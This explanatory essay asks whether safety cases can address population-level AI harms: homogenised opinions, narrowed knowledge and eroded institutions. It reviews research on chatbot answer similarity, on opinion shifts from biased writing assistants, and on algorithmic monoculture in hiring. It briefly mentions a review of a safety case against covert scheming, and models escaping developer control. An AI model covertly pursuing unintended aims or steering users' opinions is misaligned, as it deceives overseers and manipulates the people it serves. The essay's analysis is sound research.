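# Can a safety case cover harms that AI does to a whole population?

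## What is a safety case, and what is a population-level harm?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated context of use. Companies that run nuclear power stations, oil platforms and railways in the United Kingdom have written safety cases for decades, usually because regulators require one before they can operate. Since about 2024, AI companies, academics and government institutes have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They have mostly focused on disasters, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

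A population-level harm can be seen in the state of a whole population or its institutions, but not necessarily in any single use of a product. For example, if millions of people take advice from a few similar chatbots and their opinions grow more alike, the overall change may be a loss even if each conversation is harmless. Researchers and critics disagree about whether a provider (the company that develops an AI model or service and offers it to others) could write a safety case for this kind of harm.

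### From Windscale to frontier AI

In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act two years later. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the safety case to that Act and its 1965 revision, which introduced licences for nuclear sites and required operators to produce a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start to 1965.

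The practice of arguing for safety before building began a little later, partly in response to a construction delay. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the nuclear inspectorate stopped work on the Hartlepool reactors in the early 1970s because one inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The redesign took nearly 18 months. The national electricity utility feared more such demands late in construction, and this led to the preliminary safety report, which comes before construction.

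Other British industries followed, often after accidents of their own: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways in 1994, and defence from the mid-1990s. Sujan and colleagues describe a wider change in regulation behind this. Regulators used to write detailed technical rules for operators to follow. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that it has met it, using whatever argument suits its own plant. A particular organisation, the duty holder, must therefore make the safety case and answer for it. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British inspectors, says that a safety case has to show how arguments connect its claims to evidence, and that a condition of every nuclear site licence obliges the licensee to produce an adequate case for any operation that may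 affect safety.

A safety case can succeed while conceding that some harm will occur, provided that someone has said how much is tolerable. In British practice, risks fall into three regions. If the risk is in the highest region, nobody may run the system. If it is in the middle region, the operator may run the system only if reducing the risk further is impracticable or would cost grossly more than it is worth. Risks in the lowest region need no further reduction.

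Safety cases have a poor record in places. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled his inquiry's findings that the manufacturers took four years to produce the document, that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were left open or badly mitigated. He called this "paper safety". Sujan and colleagues add that industries adopted safety cases because stating one's reasoning seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit, and that there is little evidence on whether they reduce accidents. Airliner certification has an excellent record and does not use them.

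Safety cases for AI are still at an early stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI*, from 2024, said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still called safety cases an "aspirational north star", while arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Covering population-level harm would therefore extend a method that AI developers have not yet made work for the harms they first had in mind.

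### The four parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrates each part with an imaginary large language model.

The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the system has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI watches for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also sets when the case expires. The developer allows for a certain amount of improvement in the model's abilities after release, and must write a new case once the model improves by more than that. In older safety engineering terms, the scope defines the system boundary, meaning which parts, people and conditions the analysis covers.

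The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The sample objective that Buhl and colleagues offer is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, and they count as unacceptable a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Written out, the developer has to support this:

P(the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths in a given year) < 10⁻⁷

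A statement like this is the safety case's top-level claim, the one the whole case is meant to support. The arguments break it into smaller claims that together imply it. The usual argument for present models is that they are unable to cause such an event, because it would require certain dangerous capabilities and they have none of them. Evidence must then support the smaller claims. It can include tests of the model's capabilities, reports from outsiders who tried to make it misbehave, or expert opinions on where the dangerous thresholds lie.

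Nobody could check the figure of one in ten million by waiting, but people can still argue for or against the claim because its wording is specific in three ways. First, it concerns a countable event. At the end of the year people can say whether a single event caused 1,000 deaths, and beforehand an analyst can list the steps that would lead to such an event and look for a step that the model cannot manage. Second, it names a system, so there is something definite to test, restrict or withdraw. Third, it fixes a period, without which a probability of this sort has no meaning. For example, a system that stayed exactly at the limit for ten years would have a total risk of about one in a million.

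Reviewers struggle to assess a safety case when one of these elements is missing. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers never intended. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and had written elsewhere that society should judge what counts. The reviewers said they could not assess an unspecified property, and set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a case with a lower threshold, $10 million, for an AI agent that writes code for a robot manufacturer. The harm may come years after the agent writes the code,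 but the case has a narrow boundary that includes only the agent, its human overseers, the checks on its code and the physical safety controls on the robots.

The threshold in the DeepMind review depends on "a single incident". A slow change in public opinion, however large, contains no such incident, so it could never cross the threshold.

Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk to include serious disruption of the social and political order, as well as deaths and economic damage, but their sample objective counts only deaths. In a footnote, they acknowledge that a safety case may also need arguments about the "diffuse effects of widespread use of the system". They do not develop this point, explaining that they focus on dangerous capabilities because the companies' own safety policies do. As Barrett and colleagues observe, DeepMind's safety framework leaves out structural risks, which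 arise from the interaction of many agents, even though the company's researchers have written about them.

That choice is open to challenge by the standards of safety engineering. Safety engineers begin by asking which hazards a system presents, and Feakins and colleagues criticize writers on AI safety cases because they have tended to start from catastrophe and leave aside lesser or different harms. They also ask who gets to decide which harms belong in the case. Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with physical and environmental harm, and more recently with some psychological harm, so its existing lists of hazards offer little help with harms to public opinion or institutions.

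### Harms that are sums and harms that are not

Legal scholarship offers terms for the missing harms. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three kinds by whose interest is set back. Her main example is a face-recognition system that works badly on people of colour. When its errors lead to wrongful discrimination against someone, that person suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to the people of colour who are subject to the system, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, here the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens as equals. People hold that interest whatever their colour and whether or not the system ever scans their face. Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond any sum of the individual harms.

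For a safety case, the important distinction is between population-level harms that are the sum of harms to individuals and those that are not. Suppose a service has 100 million users and seriously injures one in every 100,000 of them in a year. That makes 1,000 victims, as many as in Buhl's sample event, but injured at different times and places. A provider could in principle estimate the injury rate from a sample of uses and multiply to get the total. This may be hard to measure because, as Smuha points out, people may not notice the injury or may think it too small to complain about. But the harm can still be found by examining a single case closely enough.

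Multiplying the harm in a single case by the number of cases cannot measure population-level harm when the single case contains no harm. Smuha's face-recognition example is not quite of this kind, because fixing the system's errors would remove most of the societal harm along with the individual harm, but two other examples come closer.

The first is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of what people write, think or choose. Imagine a population that divides evenly among ten views on some question. Two people picked at random will agree one time in ten. If everyone then consults similar chatbots, and people drift until 55% hold one view and 5% hold each of the other nine, two random people will agree about one time in three. Yet every person may hold a reasonable view, and may have reached it after a helpful and accurate conversation. Variety belongs to the whole distribution, and one person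 cannot have more or less of it. A tester who read the conversations one at a time, however carefully, would find nothing to report. (Whether the drift is bad is a separate matter; people also converge when they learn the truth.)

The second is the erosion of institutions, and the example draws on Smuha. Officials in a welfare office or a court use an AI system to help them decide cases. Formally, the system only advises, but the officials have a backlog and may lack the knowledge to judge whether the advice is sound, so they tend to approve it. Some applicants may get wrong decisions, which are individual harms with individual remedies. But even if every decision is correct, the institution is damaged if no official can give the reasons for a decision or answer for its legality. That damage affects everyone who relies on the rule of law, including people who never apply for anything. An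 institution can lose its function in this way while its error rate stays flat or even falls.

### The two objections

Critics have two main reasons for thinking that no safety case could cover harms like these.

Population-level harms have no system boundary. An engineer can draw a boundary around a reactor, or around a coding agent and the checks on its work. But the variety of a country's opinions depends on several providers' models, on what users tell one another afterwards, and on schools, newspapers and search engines, so it is hard to name anything an analyst could safely leave out. Even for more ordinary risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers have little guidance on where to draw boundaries when a system combines parts from different vendors, as frontier AI systems do.

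The other is that nobody can trace the harms to one product. Smuha finds a causal link hard to establish even for individual harm, because both the systems and the way companies use them are opaque. Homogenisation would be hard to trace even with full information, because one provider's effect on the population depends on what other providers do. Suppose two providers each serve half the population, and the first draws all its users to one view. If the second draws its users to the same view, everyone agrees, but if it draws them to the opposite view, the country splits in half, even though the first provider has done the same thing in both cases.

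The first objection is to the words "the system" in the sample objective, and the second is to the word "causes". Answering one need not answer the other. For example, a regulator might draw the boundary around the whole market and still be unable to say which company caused which harm.

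## What has been measured of AI's effects on opinion and institutions?

The imaginary population described earlier splits evenly among ten views until chatbots draw most people to one. For this to happen in reality, chatbots would have to give similar answers, people would have to adopt those answers in what they write and think, and the change would have to last after they stop using the chatbot. Researchers have measured chatbots' answers in most detail, people's writing fairly well, and people's opinions only in short experiments. They have hardly measured effects on institutions.

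### Do chatbots give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and gave each one 50 times to each of more than 70 models. They compared the answers using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, from near 0 for unrelated texts to near 1 for texts that are much alike. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe the same iPhone case.

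It's hard to know whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in ideas, and Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

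Schaeffer and colleagues also rechecked the original paper's main example, in which metaphors for time from 25 models seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. They collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver came fourth, at 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and was followed by many rarer images. In a set of 2,150 answers that the original researchers supplied, the shares were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weavers. One dominant image is, if anything, more uniform than two. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and leave open whether there is one.

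Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests, but other researchers have made such comparisons on narrower tasks. Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett gave verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and that the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) re-analyses four studies of idea generation and reports that the AI-generated ideas were less diverse than the human ones in all five of their datasets. The difference probably persists on everyday requests, but its size there is unknown.

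Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured something closer to the raw material of opinion, namely the factual claims that models make. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the diversity of each model's claims:

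D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i, and D is the effective number of different claims. In the imaginary population, D would be 10 when people divide evenly among the ten views, and about 5.3 when 55% hold one view and 5% hold each of the others.

Every model was less diverse than a baseline of up to 40 web pages from a Google search. The search results averaged 3,110 on the diversity measure, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5, which averaged 2,621. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than search, but the paper's averages imply about 16%. Diversity had risen over time in every family of models except Qwen, contrary to the usual warnings of a "knowledge collapse". Letting models consult web pages raised diversity further, while larger models were less diverse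 than smaller ones.

A provider could repeat this measurement on its own models, so it is attractive as evidence. But it measures only what is available to readers. Someone who searches the web may read two pages rather than 40, and someone who uses a chatbot may ask follow-up questions. Wright and colleagues did not observe any readers, so inferring a narrowing of public knowledge from their results is an extrapolation.

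### Are people's writing and ideas growing more alike?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026) is the largest study of writing. It covers more than 880,000 texts, and its main result is that the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, meaning that texts now differ less in how complex their language is.

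That figure comes from an experiment in which three models polished 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. The rewritten texts kept their meaning but mostly varied less in complexity. The effect depended on the model and the instruction. When Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, the variance halved, but when it corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose. The 21–50% is therefore an estimate of what happens when a model rewrites every text, and nobody has observed a fall of that size on a real platform.

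Sourati and colleagues looked for a fall in variance on real platforms, using monthly data from 2018 onwards on Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and articles from Patch, an American local news site. Variance trended downwards in all three after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The abstracts were already growing more alike before then, but their variance fell faster after the release.

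The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and for Reddit, but not for Patch. Neither the Reddit result nor the Patch result is strong, because the Reddit link used a lag of 20 months in a series with only two years of data after ChatGPT, and the Patch series stops after one year. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles, but this does not fit well with their choice of Patch, which they picked because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do. This part of the study observes real populations of writers, but it measures their style and not their ideas.

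Research on ideas has mostly used experiments. According to *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, an early one by Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to generative AI made individual stories more novel but the whole set less diverse. A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies comparing people working with and without AI, and found that the AI users' output was more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more similar to its peers than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

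AI use made people's ideas more alike, most strongly when they had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small effect when they compared real essays and artworks from before and after the new tools spread, and some sign that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Both findings rest on few studies. Whether the effect persists matters a great deal for a population-level harm, because an effect that ends with the session is much easier to reverse.

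The tool's design also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse than their initial ones when the AI asked them questions. When it made suggestions, it narrowed their ideas in one task but kept diversity high in a product-invention task. A provider might therefore be able to limit homogenisation by changing how its service behaves.

The best observation of ideas in a real population comes from American college admissions. *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared the personal statements of 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but contained less varied ideas, both within each essay and between essays. Raters still judged them more creative. This comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the same years, but the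 researchers had registered their hypothesis in advance, and three controlled experiments suggested that AI use was a cause. The choice of measure also matters, because a monitor that tracked only words would have shown diversity increasing.

### Do people's opinions change?

AI editing can make writing a less reliable guide to its author's politics. Sourati and colleagues found that software that predicts an author's traits mislabelled Republicans as Democrats more often after AI had polished their texts. A regulator who tracked public opinion through online posts could therefore record a political shift when only the wording had changed.

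People may also accept a model's wording as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions, and a model turned each person's rating, notes or draft into a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Some paragraphs may have needed no editing because the model had based them on the person's own view.

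Experiments that ask people directly for their opinions do find effects. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an early one with 1,506 participants. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes two later ones by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first of these, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools, some of them with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour such tests. On a five-point scale, the opinions of people given the tool ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

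In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, gave some of them biased suggestions on the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved towards the tool's position, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias made no difference.

One reason may be that a writing assistant changes where ideas come from. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions. The interviews suggest that writers stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and expand on the AI's suggestions.

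A similar effect appears in web search. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock results pages on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to the summary's stance than people who saw no summary did.

These experiments establish that AI can influence stated opinions, but not that it homogenises them, partly because they don't measure effects across a whole population or over long periods. Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, said in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. He was extrapolating from a short experiment with a deliberately biased tool. Nobody knows whether the shift in opinion lasts for weeks, or how far rival assistants, friends and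 newspapers would offset it.

The second gap is that a shift in opinion need not reduce variety. If everyone in a country moved half a point in the same direction, their opinions would differ as much as before. Variety would fall if opponents of a policy moved towards its supporters and the supporters stayed where they were. To detect a fall caused by AI, researchers would have to track the whole spread of opinion over time and estimate what would have happened without AI. None of these experiments did so.

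### What has anyone measured in institutions?

The case that AI erodes institutions rests mostly on proposed mechanisms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose bargaining power, even if no system has seized control and each replacement made sense to whoever chose it. A loss in one area can also weaken defences in another. For example, people with less economic power may find it harder to win political protection.

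In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. People in a court or university learn by doing the work, challenge each other's reasoning and take responsibility for the outcome. An AI system that supplies a finished answer can leave them no occasion to do any of these things. The welfare office whose officials approve advice they cannot explain would be an example.

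Both arguments are plausible and would be hard to refute with the data institutions usually collect. Courts, for example, count cases and delays but rarely record whether a judge could have reached the decision unaided. AI might also strengthen some institutions, for instance by clearing backlogs or catching errors, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

One of the few measurements from inside an institution comes from research funding. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examines grant proposals and awards at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, the data included 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from 2021 to 2025. Proposals with more signs of AI use were more similar to work that the same agency had recently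 funded.

The researchers also had AI reword existing abstracts, which barely changed how distinctive the abstracts were. This suggests that the ideas themselves were converging and not just the language, according to Kellogg School of Management's *AI is changing who wins research grants*. This result does not show that AI caused the convergence, because scientists who use AI heavily may have been more conventional to begin with.

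At the NIH, proposals with more AI use were more likely to succeed and led to more publications, though not to more of the most highly cited ones. The researchers found no comparable association at the NSF. It would be a stretch to call either result institutional erosion, because the agencies still reviewed proposals and funded research. The study measured the variety of the proposals they received and chose, but did not measure how well reviewers could judge them.

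The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts wrote with the backing of more than 30 governments, is similarly cautious. Its discussion of systemic risks concentrates on jobs and human autonomy. It found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also cited early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept its output without enough scrutiny. These effects on individuals could contribute to the erosion that Hartzog and Silbey describe, but an institution may have checks that compensate for them.

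Experiments have shown that AI rewriting usually reduces variety in style, that AI assistance tends to make people's ideas somewhat more alike, and that biased assistants can shift people's stated opinions in the short term. Data on application essays and research grants suggest that ideas are already converging in some real populations, though AI may not be the only cause. The claims that AI has made a whole country's opinions more alike or has stopped an institution from doing its job are still conjecture.

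## Why do critics say that these harms have no system boundary?

Suppose better data confirmed that chatbots were making a country's opinions more alike. A provider addressing this in a safety case would first have to state which system the case covered. Critics doubt that it could give a satisfactory answer, because the harm would extend beyond any single product.

### What a boundary is for

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out a method for finding hazards in complex systems. The analyst begins with losses, meaning outcomes that people want to avoid, such as deaths. The next step is to draw the system boundary and look inside it for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside are bad enough:

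hazard + worst-case environment ⇒ loss

If a nuclear power station releases radioactive material, the wind and the distance to the nearest city affect how many people die. The station's engineers control neither, so the analyst leaves both outside the system boundary and defines the hazard as the release. Without a boundary, nobody could distinguish the events the engineers must prevent from the conditions they must accept.

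A useful hazard is also a state that the system never needs to be in. Any aircraft in flight could crash, but airlines have to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not a useful hazard. "Two aircraft closer than the minimum separation" is useful because no flight requires it.

Homogenisation fits this scheme badly. The loss is a fall in the variety of opinion, but it is hard to identify a state of the chatbot that counts as the hazard. Variety falls because millions of people receive good answers that resemble one another, and the service exists to give good answers to millions of people. To a provider, the hazard therefore looks like "aircraft in flight", a condition the system needs to do its job. The closest equivalent to a separation rule would be a limit on how similar different providers' answers may be. No provider can guarantee that limit alone, because it depends on other providers' answers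 too, just as the distance between two aircraft depends on both.

### Risks that no single model contains

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, develop this point into a general framework. They borrow the idea of systemic risk from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system as opposed to the failure of one bank. They use four criteria to assess whether a risk from AI is systemic:

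- the expected damage is large in scale and scope
- the collective harm exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals
- the harm may be irreversible
- the parts are so interconnected that failures can spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to false statements by chatbots. ChatGPT wrongly connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but by their criteria the harm would not be systemic if such cases stayed exceptional. It would become systemic if plausible falsehoods spread so widely that people lost trust in their sources of information, including evidence in court. If AI made a country's opinions more alike, the harm would be large and collective by definition. Nobody knows whether it would be irreversible, since few studies have followed people after they stop using AI.

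The framework also has four levels at which systemic risks can arise. The first is a single model that many organisations use, so its biases appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. The second is a group of models from different companies that fail in similar ways because they share training data or design. The third is a model combined with a platform, as when Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent and X spread them. The fourth is a model that has become part of an institution, as when a predictive policing system carries past bias into decisions about where to send officers.

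Only the first of these levels resembles the usual subject of an AI safety case, and even there the harm depends on how many organisations have adopted the model. European law has the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act links systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that research on finance has long held that systemic risk comes from interactions between components. They prefer the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on elections and public debate, among other things. But legal scholars have found it unclear whether that law requires a platform to assess a recommendation algorithm, the platform as a whole, or the wider digital ecosystem.

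*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) makes the broader criticism that the 2025 International AI Safety Report defines a system too narrowly, as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or content filter. People who draw the boundary there will overlook remedies outside it, such as training users, changing working procedures or banning a use, and will tend to confuse safety with reliability. An accurate face-recognition system can be dangerous if someone wants to use it to persecute a minority, while an unreliable weather forecast can be harmless in aviation because pilots know how to respond when the weather changes. Dobbe concludes that nobody can call a model safe in isolation, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

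That conclusion is too strong for some risks. If a model cannot help anyone make a weapon in any setting, its developer can argue that it poses no weapons risk, even without knowing where people will use it. But a developer could not make this kind of argument about homogenisation, because a model can cause it without any dangerous capability, just by writing answers that people want to adopt.

Dobbe, like Hacker and colleagues, wants analysts to include the people and organisations around a model rather than give up. The claim that no safety case could ever cover population-level harm is stronger than theirs and needs further argument.

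### Emergence is not the obstacle

One such argument would be that these harms are emergent, meaning that they arise from interactions and cannot be found in any component. But safety engineers routinely deal with emergent properties. Engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* argues that safety is itself an emergent property. Whether a valve or a line of software is safe depends on what surrounds it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same view to AI and points out that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended.

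Leveson and Thomas give an example from the coast of Washington state, where a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though both the ferries and the devices had worked.

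Safety engineering can address emergent harms, as it does with mid-air collisions, because air traffic control operates at a level above the airlines. Leveson and Thomas imagine every airline choosing its own routes and times, and all of them trying to land at Chicago at 5 pm. Air traffic controllers prevent this, sometimes by giving a flight a worse route than it would have chosen. They can do this because they know where the aircraft are, have the authority to give orders, and have a rule to enforce about how far apart aircraft must stay.

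No institution oversees the variety of a country's opinions the way air traffic control oversees flights. Nobody measures that variety continuously, there is no agreement on how much is enough, and nobody has the authority to make all chatbot providers change their answers. There is good reason to hesitate before creating such an authority, because a body that could adjust the variety of public opinion might be more dangerous than the chatbots. A regulator could set rules only for products, but it would still have to work out which rules would protect variety.

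Leveson would probably treat the missing controller as a design flaw that people could correct. She argues that her methods apply to social systems that nobody designed, including the financial system that began to collapse in 2007, and she counts law, regulation and culture as possible controls. On this view, the obstacle is how societies have organised themselves so far, not the nature of the harm.

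### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

The critics are right that good components can make a bad whole, and a model of hiring shows how. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it would give both firms the same ranking, whereas their evaluators make mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

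Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two competing firms can both end up worse off by adopting a more accurate hiring algorithm. Their theorem assumes that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. It also assumes that a firm that hires second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will rationally adopt, although both would do better if they both used human evaluators.

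A case with three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0, is small enough to work out by hand. It uses a standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm. An evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. The average values of the people hired are as follows:

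| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm A | 6.36 | 6.15 |
| Both firms | 6.17 | 6.17 |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whatever firm B does. It gets 6.36 instead of 6.21 if B uses an evaluator, and 6.17 instead of 6.15 if B uses the algorithm. The same is true for B, so both adopt the algorithm and both drop from 6.21 to 6.17. They do worse because they now make the same mistakes. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm will hire that person, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed the error. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use evaluators.

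The vendor could test its algorithm as thoroughly as it liked and truthfully report that it was more accurate than a human evaluator. But the tests would not reveal the loss, which appears only when both firms use the algorithm.

The loss in this example is only 0.7%. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate similarly modest losses, with a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in a case with three firms and four candidates, and a loss of about 4% in another case. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. But they also construct cases in which the total value of the hires is negative, because an employee can cost more than they produce.

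Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, have since put a limit on the damage. (This is Robert Kleinberg, and the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They assume that no hire has negative value and that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Then, for any number of firms and sources of advice, firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half the total value of the best possible choices. The guarantee weakens if the advice is systematically biased, and disappears if the bias is large enough.

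A guarantee of half is not very comforting in practice, but the form of the result is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a safety case. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a limit on the harm to the whole group from a condition that each source of advice can satisfy separately. They can do this because they specify exactly how the firms interact. Nobody has a comparably complete model of how people form opinions, so nobody can yet say which condition each chatbot should meet.

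The hiring model also shows that the objection depends on the number of vendors. With a single vendor, a boundary around the vendor and its customers contains the whole problem. If the vendor could send each firm an independent ranking of the same accuracy, the average hire in the example would be worth 6.30, more than either firm achieved with evaluators. But if two rival vendors each served one firm, and their algorithms made the same mistakes because they had learned from the same data, neither vendor could find the problem by studying only its own product and customer.

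### Can an analyst widen the boundary?

A natural reply to the critics is that a system is an abstraction and the analyst may draw its boundary anywhere. Leveson agrees with both points. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes an analysis with a wide boundary, which includes both the process in which people use an algorithm and the wider processes meant to keep its use safe. The opacity of a decision-making algorithm can then count as a hazard.

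This is a good answer for the welfare office whose officials approve advice that they cannot explain. A boundary around the office contains the harm, and its managers can restrict the algorithm's role, hire more staff or require officials to write their own reasons. The office, rather than the AI provider, would be the duty holder. The boundary objection is therefore much weaker when AI erodes a particular institution than when it homogenises opinion.

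Widening the boundary further can bring in factors that a company cannot control. Leveson recommends including the conditions over which the designer has some control, and she holds designers responsible only for factors they can control. Kroll and colleagues deliberately define an AI system more broadly, to include incentives, cultural beliefs, and political and economic forces as well as software. Their definition helps explain how a disaster happened, but a company could not meaningfully sign a safety case for a country's cultural beliefs.

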